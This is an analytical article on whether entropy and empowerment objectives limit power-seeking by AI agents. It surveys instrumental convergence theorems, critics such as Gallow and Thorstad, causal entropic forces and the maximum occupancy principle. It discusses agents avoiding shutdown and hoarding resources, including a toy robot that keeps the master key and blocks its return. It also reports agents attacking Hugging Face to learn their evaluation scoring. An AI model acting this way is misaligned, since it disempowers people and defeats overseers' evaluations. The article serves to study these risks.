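# Entropy and empowerment objectives: do they limit power-seeking by AI agents?

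## Options, order and power: the ideas needed

Entropy and empowerment objectives reward an artificial agent for some general feature of its situation. That feature may be how orderly and predictable the agent's surroundings are, how many different futures the agent could still bring about, or how many futures some person could still bring about. An ordinary objective instead rewards the agent for a particular result, such as winning a chess game or delivering a parcel.

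For people who work on AI safety, much of the appeal of these objectives is that they seem to need no list of everything people care about. Nobody has managed to write such a list, and an agent given an incomplete one may harm whatever is missing from it. But an objective of keeping things orderly, or of keeping options open, might push a capable AI to seize resources and cause damage instead of preventing it from doing so. This worry comes from an older argument about goals in general, which is easier to state with a few terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards.

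### Agents, policies and rewards

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length survey of the field, describes an agent as a system that interacts with an environment step by step. At each step the environment is in some state, which for a household robot might include which room it is in, which doors are open and how full its battery is. The agent picks an action and the environment moves to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. A policy is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state. The reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, and the agent's task is to find a policy that maximizes the expected sum of those numbers.

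Most versions also discount future rewards, multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. A reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value with $\gamma = 0.9$, and about 90% with $\gamma = 0.99$. Discounting affects whether an agent gathers resources, because gathering them usually takes effort now and brings rewards later. An agent that gives next week's rewards very little weight has little reason to get a key it won't need until then.

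### Why resources and options suit almost any goal

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2007) argued that an AI system with a harmless goal can still be harmful. Omohundro claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These include protecting themselves and acquiring resources. In a 2008 talk, later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gave the example of a robot that only plays chess. The robot can't play if it is switched off, so its objective gives a very low score to any action that lets this happen. Extra space, time, free energy and matter would help it play more chess, as they would help with nearly any other goal, and its goal doesn't account for the harm to whoever had those resources before.

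Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues as a means to something else. The thesis holds that some instrumental goals are convergent, meaning that in most circumstances they make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, whatever that goal is. Many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them. Bostrom listed five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology, and resources. For example, a superintelligent system whose only final goal was to calculate the digits of pi would, in many situations, have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and remove threats to itself.

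One of Bostrom's cases bears directly on objectives about order, because it shows that a local, tidy goal can be pursued by far-reaching and disorderly means. A superintelligence that cares only about what happens inside one small volume of space still has reason to harvest resources far outside it, because it could use them to build stronger defences around that volume or more computers to work out how best to arrange it.

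Bostrom qualified the thesis. He noted that gathering resources may not be worth the effort for an agent that has no easy way to acquire them or turn them into something useful, and that rivals may already hold everything within reach. He also noted that the thesis predicts the kinds of means an agent would pursue, but not its particular actions.

Later authors have grouped these means under the heading of power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, includes keeping one's options open among the proposed convergent goals, and observes that many or all of these goals, including survival and information, are ways of having or gaining power. Power-seeking, then, is acting to increase one's own ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. An agent's options are the future states it could still reach by its own choices.

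The thesis has its sceptics. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, separates two claims that people often run together: that something would be useful to have, and that it would be rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help most people with most of their aims, yet few of them try to become one, because the attempt would eat up time they value more and would probably fail. An agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources on the way to the shop, since hoarding delays the milk. Gallow asks what an ideally rational agent with randomly chosen desires would do, and finds no general bias towards survival or towards resources. There is, however, a bias towards choices that leave more choices available later. So on the one item that matters most for empowerment objectives, a leading critic and the defenders of the thesis largely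 agree. (The formal results behind both positions come in the next section.)

Gallow's milk example also shows the problem with making options the goal itself. For an agent with an ordinary goal, such as getting milk or winning at chess, options are a means, and past some point acquiring another key or computer hinders the goal more than it helps. If the agent is instead rewarded for the number of rooms within its reach, it has no other aim that would make another key not worth fetching. Effort, risk and discounting may still hold it back, but it now seeks options as its purpose rather than gaining them as a by-product of rational planning. Any proposal to reward open options has to deal with this difficulty.

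### Entropy and mutual information

In information theory, entropy measures how uncertain or spread out a set of possibilities is. If possibility $i$ has probability $p_i$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

and the base-2 logarithm makes the answer come out in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has none. A robot that is equally likely to be in any of eight rooms has an entropy of 3 bits, which is also the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find it. If the robot spends half its time in one room and divides the rest evenly among the other seven, the figure drops to 2.4 bits, although it still visits all eight.

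For $n$ equally likely possibilities, the formula simplifies to $\log_2 n$. Each doubling of $n$ adds one bit, so going from one room to two adds as much as going from four to eight.

Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one thing tells an observer about another. For an action $A$ and the state $S$ that follows it,

$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A),$$

which is the uncertainty about the state before anyone learns the action, minus the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Imagine a lift with eight buttons, and a passenger who presses each of them equally often. If every button leads to its own floor, the floor has an entropy of 3 bits, knowing the button removes all of it, and the mutual information is 3 bits. If four buttons lead to the first floor and four to the second, it is 1 bit. If the wires are cut and the lift stops at random, the floor still has an entropy of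 3 bits but the mutual information is zero. The lift that works and the broken one are equally unpredictable to someone watching the doors from outside. Only the first gives the passenger any control, and entropy alone cannot tell the two apart.

### Three things with one name

"Entropy" has three meanings in this literature, and an argument that holds for one often fails for the others.

Thermodynamic entropy is a property of matter, measured in joules per kelvin. It reflects how many microscopic arrangements of atoms fit what an object looks like from outside. The mathematics has the same form as that of information entropy, and one bit corresponds to about $9.6 \times 10^{-24}$ joules per kelvin. A battery that gives off one joule of heat in a warm room therefore adds about $3.5 \times 10^{20}$ bits, while finding out which of eight rooms a robot is in removes three. A cleaning robot can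 make a house look far more orderly while raising the physical entropy of the world, as every working machine does, so an instruction to keep entropy low has to specify which entropy.

State entropy has two versions that are easy to confuse. One covers the states, or situations, that an agent actually enters, and the other covers those it could reach. A robot that holds a master key but sits all day in one room enters only one state, so its entropy under the first version is zero, even though it could be in any of eight rooms by evening. Most of the proposals below concern one of these versions.

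Policy entropy is the randomness of an agent's choices. Ordinary reinforcement learning often adds a bonus for it to encourage exploration. In the form given in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025), the agent maximises its reward plus $\alpha H(\pi(\cdot \mid s))$, where $H$ is entropy, $\pi(\cdot \mid s)$ is the policy's probabilities for the actions in state $s$, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bonus. *Marginalized State Distribution Entropy Regularization in Policy Optimization* (2019) explains that the bonus stops a policy from settling too early on one fixed action per state. For language models, *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) averages the entropy of the model's choice of each successive token (a word or a piece of one) over the length of the answer.

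This bonus is not the subject here, because random behaviour does not measure how many options an agent has open. *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor, 2021) describes an agent with three actions, two of which lead to the same state. Choosing all three equally often maximises policy entropy, at 1.58 bits, but the agent then lands in the shared state two times out of three, and the entropy of the next state is only 0.92 bits. If the agent instead chooses the action that leads to the other state half the time, and each of the remaining two a quarter of the time, policy entropy falls to 1.5 bits while the entropy of the next state rises to its maximum of 1 bit. In the extreme case, an agent in a cell could have high policy entropy by pressing a hundred buttons at random, even though none of them opens the door.

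### Up or down, whose, and goal or limit

Even among proposals about the entropy of states, some reward raising it and others reward lowering it. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (2023) describes a method called surprise maximisation. The agent keeps a running estimate, $p(s)$, of how often it is in each state $s$, and its reward for entering that state is $-\log p(s)$. With base-2 logarithms, a room where it spends half its time gives a reward of 1 bit and a room where it spends an eighth of its time gives 3, so the agent gets more reward by going where it seldom goes. Without the minus sign, familiar states give the most reward. This is surprise minimisation, the basis of the proposals that reward order. Other proposals instead maximise causal path entropy, which is the entropy of the paths a system could take from its present state up to some time limit.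 Empowerment, the most information that an agent's actions could carry to its later states, is also meant to be maximised, but it rewards control rather than mere variety.

Whether an objective rewards increasing or decreasing entropy or empowerment does not determine whether it restrains power-seeking. For example, an agent rewarded for reducing entropy might make its surroundings predictable by leaving them alone or by confining everything that moves. Two other features of a proposal matter more.

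An entropy or empowerment measure can count the agent's own options or order, those of the person it serves, or those of everyone its actions affect. This choice would hardly matter if an agent's gains never came at anyone's expense. Gallow warns against assuming a conflict, because if power means the ability to pursue one's own ends, and nobody knows the agent's ends, there is no reason to think its power and humanity's must trade off. But they do trade off when both depend on the same scarce thing, such as land, electricity or the only master key to a building.

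The measure can also be used as either a goal or a limit. If it is a goal, the agent tries to get as much of the measured quantity as possible. If it is a limit, it restricts how the agent pursues some other goal. For example, an agent sent to fetch a parcel might lose points for every option it takes away from other people on the way. This kind of limit needs a baseline, such as the result of doing nothing, against which to measure the loss.

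A modest goal does not necessarily limit an agent's use of resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check the number repeatedly, becoming slightly more certain each time. It has no reason to stop as long as checking has no downside for it and no better action is available.

### The eight-room example

We will test every objective on one small case. A robot and a person share a building with eight rooms, numbered 1 to 8. If the robot leaves things alone, it can reach two of the rooms and the person can reach four. The robot has four possible actions.

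| The robot's action | Rooms the robot can reach | Rooms the person can reach |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Leave things alone | 2 (1 bit) | 4 (2 bits) |
| (b) Take the master key | 8 (3 bits) | 1 (0 bits) |
| (c) Give the person a key of their own | 1 (0 bits) | 8 (3 bits) |
| (d) Lock everything | 1 (0 bits) | 1 (0 bits) |

The figures in brackets are the base-2 logarithms of the room counts. Each is the entropy of a position chosen uniformly at random from the rooms within reach. In this example the chooser always arrives at the chosen room, so each figure is also the mutual information between the room chosen and the room reached.

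The larger set of rooms always contains the smaller one. Anyone who can reach two rooms can reach rooms 1 and 2, and anyone who can reach four can reach rooms 1 to 4. Without this rule, counting rooms could mislead. Suppose an action swapped rooms 1 and 2 for rooms 3, 4 and 5. The number of options would go up, but an agent that needed something in room 1 would be worse off. Tarsney proves that no notion of power that is useful for most goals can rank every such pair. When the sets are nested, a larger count means that the agent keeps every old option and gains new ones.

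If the robot takes the master key, the person loses access to rooms 2, 3 and 4 and keeps only room 1. If the robot gives the person a key, the robot loses access to room 2 and the person gains access to rooms 5 to 8. If the robot locks everything, the person again loses access to rooms 2, 3 and 4, and the robot also loses access to room 2.

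## Why many goals favour keeping options open

Omohundro and Bostrom argued for instrumental convergence from examples, such as a chess-playing robot and a machine that calculates pi. These examples make the idea plausible, but they don't show how many goals would lead an agent to gather options, or under what conditions. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave a formal answer for a simplified class of environments, and most later theorems on the subject build on it.

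### Power as an average over goals

Turner and colleagues start with an environment that has states, actions and rules for moving between states, but no rewards. They then consider every possible way of attaching rewards to the states, and ask what the best policy is for each. This lets them study what an agent would tend to do when nobody knows its goal.

Their measure of power follows a common view in philosophy, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a reward function $R$, let $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ be the largest discounted total that any policy can earn from state $s$. This number captures how well the agent can do at one goal from that state, and its average over many reward functions captures how well the agent can do at goals in general. With two adjustments, the definition is

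$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent cannot control. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. Without it, the total would grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

In the eight-room example, suppose each room's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, and the robot can move between any two rooms within its reach in one step. Its best policy is to go to the reachable room with the highest reward and stay there. The expected value of the highest of $n$ such numbers is $n/(n+1)$. A robot that can't leave room 1 therefore has a power of 1/2, a robot that can reach two rooms has 2/3, and a robot with the master key has 8/9.

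These figures depend on the choice of reward functions. If robots are only ever rewarded for being in room 1, a robot stuck in room 1 has as much power, on this definition, as one that holds the master key. Turner and colleagues point out this problem. To say anything about goals in general, they needed a comparison that doesn't depend on a particular guess about which goals are likely.

### What "most" means

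One solution is to take a reward function and shuffle which states get which rewards. The full set of shuffled versions is called an orbit. If there are eight rooms, a goal that gives one point for being in a certain room and nothing for any other has an orbit of eight goals, one for each room.

For six of those eight goals, the robot does strictly better by taking the master key, because the room it needs is one of rooms 3 to 8. For the other two, the key makes no difference, since the robot can already reach rooms 1 and 2. Taking the key is therefore not worse for any goal in the orbit, provided that fetching it carries no penalty. The fraction is also three quarters for a goal that gives every room a different value. Such a goal has 40,320 shuffled versions, and in 30,240 of them the best room is one that only the key opens.

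The general proof replaces this counting with a swap. If a goal's best room is 1 or 2, exchanging the rewards of rooms 1 and 3, and those of rooms 2 and 4, turns it into a goal whose best room is 3 or 4. Different goals stay different after the exchange, so at least as many goals favour rooms 3 to 8 as favour rooms 1 and 2. The argument works whenever a swap of this kind makes the smaller set of options match part of the larger one.

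"Most" therefore has a precise and rather modest meaning. One option beats another for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many shuffled versions favour the first as favour the second, ignoring ties. Every version counts equally, even if anyone is unlikely to build an agent with that goal. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify good reward functions and that some versions are likelier than others, but add that it may be hard to find the versions that don't reward harmful power-seeking.

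Their main theorem concerns agents that maximise average reward over an endless future, so only the situations they finally settle into matter. For most reward functions, such an agent ends up in the larger of two comparable sets of final situations. The most important application is to shutdown, which is a single final situation against all the others because an agent that has shut down can't go anywhere else. For most reward functions, the optimal policy therefore avoids it. Similarly, in the video game Pac-Man, running into a ghost ends the game, and most reward functions make it optimal to stay alive, even though few of them resemble the game's own scoring.

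The long horizon matters here because an agent with $\gamma = 0$ considers only the next state. If rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, a step towards a dead end is as likely to be best for this agent as a step towards a junction.

The results also give an agent some reason not to destroy things, but only to preserve its own options. An agent that smashes a vase permanently loses every future in which the vase is intact, so most reward functions make it optimal not to smash it straight away. For a robot with a random one-room goal, giving the person a key is slightly worse than leaving things alone, because the robot loses access to room 2. The robot has no preference between giving the person a key and locking everything, because both leave it with room 1 and the number of rooms the person can reach doesn't affect its choice.

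Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers anyone else. In the eight-room example, the person loses out because the building has only one master key, which doesn't follow from the theorem.

The best policy also doesn't always lead to more power. Turner and colleagues construct a small environment with two routes, one to a state with a power of 3/4 and the other to a state with a power of 2/3. The second route is optimal for two-thirds of randomly drawn reward functions. Power is an average over goals, so a route can score highly because it is very good for a few goals, even though it is a detour for the rest.

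### Agents that are not optimal

The theorem covers optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely. Real agents see only part of their surroundings, and training rarely makes them optimal. They may also have options they don't know about. For example, anybody could win the lottery by buying the winning ticket, but it would be odd to say they have the power to win it without knowing which ticket that is.

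*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality. It considers any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. The procedure is retargetable from a set of outcomes $A$ to another set $B$ if some shuffle turns every setting that leads to $A$ into one that leads to $B$. If there are $n$ such shuffles, and they never produce the same setting twice, then in every orbit at least $n$ times as many settings lead to $B$ as to $A$.

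The eight-room example has three such symmetries. The first swaps rooms 1 and 2 with rooms 3 and 4, the second with rooms 5 and 6, and the third with rooms 7 and 8. Together they turn every goal that the robot can satisfy without the key into three different goals that require it. Goals that require the key therefore outnumber those that don't by at least three to one, which matches the count of six to two. Turner and colleagues had left open whether more symmetries would guarantee a stronger tendency, and this result showed that they do.

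A procedure can be retargetable without being clever. A robot that picks one of the eight destinations by lottery and then goes there will need the master key for six of them. The tendency to keep options open comes from competently pursuing an outcome, whichever it is, so a robot that moves at random at each step need not show it. Turner and Tadepalli compare the difference to that between driving to a randomly chosen destination and randomly turning the steering wheel.

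Their main illustration is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and treasure. The game has far more possible screens outside the first room than inside it, so a perfect planner rewarded for what is on the screen after 1,000 steps would leave the room under most reward functions. The learning algorithm DQN never learned to leave the first room, so it wasn't retargetable, since no change to its reward could send it elsewhere. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, is probably retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods are generally more retargetable, because a useful method can train an agent for many different tasks. If so, the tendency to seek power should grow with capability.

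The result holds only if the settings range over outcomes. If the robot's goal is instead a random preference among its four actions, regardless of where they lead, taking the key is the favourite in only one case out of four. Turner and Tadepalli give a starker example, in which a game character will die unless it takes one particular action out of five. A procedure retargetable across outcomes tends to take that action and survive, while one retargetable only across actions tends to take one of the other four. They consider the second kind of agent less worrying but also less useful.

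Turner later cited this dependence on how an agent chooses when arguing against some fellow defenders of the thesis. Rob Bensinger, for example, had argued that the danger lies in plans themselves. He claimed that carrying out a random plan from all those that would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal would very probably kill everyone. Turner's *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* replies that picking "a random plan" already assumes something about how an AI selects plans. An agent with a reliable safety filter would succeed less often, but it wouldn't carry out the dangerous plans.

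One commenter answered with an analogy to two containers of gas joined by a sliding door. By closing the door at precisely the right moment, a person could in principle trap more than 55% of the particles on one side. In practice this doesn't happen, and the best simple explanation is that so few arrangements of the particles are that lopsided. The commenter left open whether AI is a similar case. Training is meant to be selective, but we can't find out how selective it is by counting plans.

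### From useful to pursued

The theorems show that keeping options open is useful for many goals in certain environments. Critics accept some version of this but question how much follows from it.

The biases that Gallow derives from randomly chosen desires in *Instrumental Divergence* (and its early draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*) may be small. Suppose the robot could already reach seven of the eight rooms. The master key would then help with only one goal in eight, and if fetching it took any effort, the robot would do better not to fetch it for the other seven. A defender of the thesis can reply that the bias is largest where there is most to gain, and that even a modest bias matters to a company deploying thousands of agents. Both points are fair, but they make the thesis a claim about probabilities that vary from case to case.

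Tarsney is more sympathetic to the thesis and tries to generalise it. The existing theorems assume that the agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards, and make substantial assumptions about the situations it faces. Tarsney allows any ranking of final outcomes, and represents ignorance of the agent's goals by drawing its utility function at random, with no outcome favoured in advance and no utility function ruled out. In this setting power is a convergent instrumental goal, though some pairs of options can't be ranked by power.

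For example, suppose the robot must choose between certain access to room 3 and a lift that stops at room 4 or room 5 with equal probability. If its goal is to be in one particular room of the three, the lift is better for two of the three goals. If its goal is to avoid one particular room, certain access to room 3 is better for two of the three. Neither choice gives more power in a sense that holds for both kinds of goal, so we can't predict what the robot will do without knowing which kind it has.

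Tarsney argues that the difficulty shrinks as an agent gets closer to absolute power. An agent that can bring about any outcome can't do better with a different set of options, whatever its goal is. The master key is a small example, since it opens every room and so is no worse than the alternatives for any of the eight goals. The thesis may therefore predict little about an agent choosing between two ordinary jobs, and rather more about one with a real chance of taking control of everything, which is the more worrying case.

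Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for an AI catastrophe needs a much stronger thesis than anyone has defended. Thorstad separates three claims:

- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

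Thorstad could use money for many goals but also cares about fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare, so wouldn't necessarily rob a bank even with no chance of getting caught. Few people who want a salary also want power over everyone else. Most agents have several goals, and each goal limits what they will do for the others.

An earlier paper, Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show*, examined what the theorems imply about existential risk. The 2026 paper concludes that they don't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and the mathematics supports Thorstad on this point. When the reward depends only on rooms, taking the key is best for six of the eight room goals. If the reward also includes a large enough penalty for shutting the person out, the robot leaves the key. Shuffling that goal's rewards would produce many goals that favour taking the key, but the designers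 didn't choose those goals.

The usual reply is that designers may fail to give an AI the other goals that would hold it back. Thorstad agrees that some misalignment is likely, but points out that the degree matters. An AI that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned but threatens no one. To cause a catastrophe, an agent would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or so much weight to something else that it outweighed that harm.

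Thorstad doubts that training will go that badly wrong, partly because language models understand a great deal about morality. Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider infecting every person with tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible reasons. This is evidence that a model can recognise an obviously terrible plan when someone describes it, but much weaker evidence about what a model will do over days of work towards a difficult target when nobody has pointed out the terrible plan.

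In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, posted on the forum LessWrong in October, Arepo (2026) objects more broadly that the thesis may be too vaguely defined to have predicted anything. Arepo places it among sweeping predictions that people made before they had data, which have rarely come true, and recommends replacing it with a framework grounded in evidence. The complaint about vagueness has some force against Bostrom, who refers to "a wide range" of goals and situations without saying how wide. It has less force against Turner and colleagues, who define power and "most" exactly. But they achieve this precision by working with small, fully observable worlds, so anyone applying their conclusion to a language model with internet access has to rely on judgement.

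### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation would score them. The blog post *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), from Don't Worry About the Vase, treats the findings as a prediction that came true, and uses instrumental convergence to explain a secondary motive, gaining knowledge and capability in general. Arepo criticises the use of instrumental convergence to explain the attack.

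The incident supports part of the thesis. Information about scoring helps an agent get a high score, and the agents sought it in ways that nobody had authorised. In Thorstad's terms, this is Goal Pursuit by at least some capable agents. But instrumental convergence is a claim about agents with very different final goals. These seven hundred agents all came from one developer and were all under evaluation, so they are much weaker evidence than seven hundred agents with unrelated goals would be. The attack is also little evidence of how far such agents would go in seeking power over people.

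### When the means becomes the goal

Most of this dispute is about agents whose goals nobody knows. When designers reward an agent for keeping its options open, they turn a common means into its final goal, so it no longer matters how many randomly chosen goals would favour that means.

After taking the key, a robot that needs to be in room 5 can use it to enter the room and then give it back without losing anything. But suppose a robot is rewarded at each step for the number of rooms it can reach, measured in bits. It gets 3 bits with the key and 1 without it. If it gives the key back, it loses 2 bits of reward on every later step, so it has a reason to keep the key and to stop anyone from taking it.

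Such a robot also has more reason to keep acquiring options than their usefulness justifies. With random rewards between 0 and 1, going from 8 rooms to 64 raises the robot's power, as Turner and colleagues define it, from about 0.89 to 0.98. Power never reaches 1, because no room can be worth more than 1. The number of bits doubles from 3 to 6, and would keep rising as more rooms were opened.

Thorstad describes an agent that learned in training to open chests with keys and, by accident, came to value the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad regards this as a failing of a very simple system, and notes that any current language model could explain the mistake. But if the designers had rewarded the agent for holding keys, the same behaviour would have been correct, and a more capable agent would have been better at it.

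## Causal entropic forces: moving towards the most possible futures

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013) proposed in *Causal Entropic Forces* that intelligence may come from keeping possible futures open. They offered this as a theory in physics, not as a way to make AI safe. They simulated simple mechanical objects, gave them no task, and pushed them at every moment towards whichever situation had the most varied possible futures. Some of the objects did things that looked purposeful, such as balancing a pole or using one object to get at another. The only goal of an AI built on this principle would be to keep its options open.

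### The force and its two settings

A stretched rubber band pulls back mainly because its long molecules can crumple in far more ways than they can straighten, so random jostling tends to crumple them. Physicists call this kind of pull an entropic force. It points towards states of higher entropy and gets stronger with temperature.

Wissner-Gross and Freer applied the idea to futures. Their causal path entropy covers every path $x(t)$ that a system might follow from its present state $X$ over a period of length $\tau$:

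$$S_c(X,\tau) = -k_B\int \Pr(x(t)\mid x(0))\,\ln \Pr(x(t)\mid x(0))\;\mathcal{D}x(t).$$

This has the same form as the entropy of a coin or a set of rooms, except that it adds up over paths, and Boltzmann's constant $k_B$ puts the answer in physical units. The force is

$$F = T_c\,\nabla_X S_c(X,\tau),$$

where $\nabla_X$ gives the direction in which causal path entropy rises most steeply.

The horizon, $\tau$, is how far ahead the futures extend. The causal path temperature, $T_c$, sets how strong the causal entropic force is compared with gravity, friction and any other forces on the system. In the simulations, the futures vary because surrounding heat gives the system random kicks. The force is in effect an average of the possible next kicks, weighted towards those that lead to more varied paths later. It is zero if the horizon is zero, if nothing in the system or its surroundings is random,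 or if all positions are equivalent.

### What the simulated objects did

In the simplest simulation, the force pushed a particle to the centre of a two-dimensional box. According to Wissner-Gross and Freer, this happens because a particle at the centre is far from the walls and so has the most varied paths ahead of it.

They then simulated a cart with a pole hanging from it. The force acted only on the cart, but the cart swung the pole up and kept it balanced. Their explanation is that an upright pole can easily reach any other angle, whereas lifting a hanging pole takes energy. A pole that kept spinning would also pass through every angle, but always in the same direction, so its momentum would vary less. This worked only when the force was strong enough to lift the pole and the horizon was longer than the pole naturally takes to swing through half a circle. Similar conditions applied to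 all four simulations.

The other two were versions of puzzles that psychologists give to animals. In the tool puzzle, a large disc stood for the animal, and a small disc was stuck in a tube too narrow for the large one. The large disc knocked a second small disc into the tube, which freed the first. In the cooperation puzzle, two discs sat in separate compartments, each with its own handle on a shared string. Pulling both ends of the string at the same time brought an object down to them much more effectively than pulling one. The discs lined up, pushed on their handles simultaneously and brought the object within reach.

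Neither puzzle rewarded a solution, but Wissner-Gross and Freer designed both so that solving them also led to more varied futures. In the second, they chose the masses and drag so that pulling together worked best, and the two discs cooperated because doing so gave each of them more varied futures.

Coordinated behaviour also doesn't require looking ahead. In Andrecut's *Entropically Driven Agents* (2025), the agents step at random into empty neighbouring squares and pause whenever they touch at least two others. They form long chains, which stretch across the whole grid once agents fill about 46% of it.

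### Kappen's objection

Kappen (2018), in *Comment*, argued that the published formula gives no force at all in these simulations. If a system's next state depends only on its present state, the entropy of a path is the sum of the entropies of its steps, each averaged over the places where the system might be by then. The simulated noise follows a bell curve, so the entropy of each step depends only on the strength of the noise, which was the same everywhere. Every step therefore adds the same amount, and the total is the same from every starting point. The force depends on differences in that total, so it is zero.

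For example, suppose some rooms form a ring, and a robot flips a coin at each step to decide which neighbouring room to enter. Ten flips give 1,024 equally likely routes, or 10 bits of path entropy, whether the ring has three rooms or a thousand. The robot could finish in any of 11 rooms in the large ring but only three in the small one. This difference doesn't affect path entropy, which depends on the routes and not on how many places they lead to.

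Wissner-Gross and Freer specify that the particle collides elastically with the walls. A path that bounces off a wall is the mirror image of one that continues straight, so by Kappen's reasoning the bounce doesn't change the entropy. Walls would change the entropy if they absorbed the particle, because some paths would then end early.

Switching to continuous time doesn't solve the problem either. As the time steps get shorter, the path entropy stops being well defined, so it is usually measured relative to a reference motion. This relative entropy can vary from place to place and might produce the reported force, but it depends on the reference motion, which Wissner-Gross and Freer don't specify.

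Kappen allows a possible exception when unobserved parts of a system affect the observed part, whose path entropy is then no longer a simple sum over steps. This might explain the tool and cooperation results, but not the box or pole results, and Wissner-Gross and Freer don't mention it as a requirement.

The simulations may still show that some kind of pressure towards varied futures can produce clever behaviour. If Kappen is right, though, we can't tell from the formula which kind. This matters for safety because an agent that counted destinations would have a reason to acquire a bigger building, whereas one that counted routes in the ring would gain nothing from it.

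### The maximum occupancy principle

Rubén Moreno-Bote and several co-authors have developed a related theory in which some states offer more choices than others, so Kappen's objection doesn't apply to it. The main statement of the theory is *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, by Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues. According to their maximum occupancy principle, the goal of behaviour is to go through the widest possible variety of actions and states in the long run.

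This reverses the reasoning behind instrumental convergence, in which Omohundro's chess robot seeks energy and survival as means to playing chess. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues, 2026) treats movement as the end, and food and water as means to keep moving. On this view, an animal gets thirsty so that it will drink and can carry on exploring.

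The value of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ is

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\alpha H(A\mid s_t) + \beta H(S'\mid s_t,a_t)\big)\right].$$

The first entropy measures the variety in the agent's choice of action, and the second measures how unpredictable the next state is once the agent has acted. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each entropy counts, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that entropy is the only smooth measure that rewards rarer paths more and adds up step by step along a path.

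Because it adds up, the value of a state can be written in terms of the values of the states that may follow it, which is known as a Bellman equation. In the simplest case, with $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and everything in bits, the best achievable value satisfies

$$V^*(s) = \log_2 \sum_a 2^{\,\gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s')}.$$

The sum has one term for each available action, and the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to its term. It therefore chooses at random when its actions lead to equally good futures, but almost always chooses an action that leads to a far better future than the rest.

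Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested this in a simulated house with four rooms, each with a food source in a corner. The agent used energy with every step. It roamed through all four rooms, but took a nearly fixed route to the food when its energy ran low. An agent rewarded for food spent most of its time near one source, and one that moved at random starved before it had seen much of the house. In another test, a simulated mouse led a cat around an obstacle to reach the food behind it. The mouse went clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, while a mouse rewarded only for staying alive went clockwise up to 90% of the time.

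*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) extended the method to agents that can't see everything. The agent had two places to look for food and had to visit each to find out whether there was any. It searched for food when its energy was 15 units or less out of 30, and roamed when it had more. The paper compared it with an agent based on active inference, a theory in which agents try to stay in preferred states and reduce their uncertainty. When the two had similar lifespans, the maximum occupancy agent travelled between the food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps, and the active inference agent did so 3.8 times.

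In both food experiments, the energy store had a fixed maximum, so hoarding was impossible, and nobody else needed the food. Although the agent stops eating when it has enough, we learn little about what such an agent would do with money or computing power, which it could keep accumulating.

### Why the agent avoids death

A dead agent's only action is to stay dead. The sum in the Bellman equation therefore has a single term, and the equation reduces to $V^* = \gamma V^*$. Since $\gamma$ is less than 1, the value must be zero. An agent that can still choose between actions has a positive value, so it avoids death without an explicit instruction to survive.

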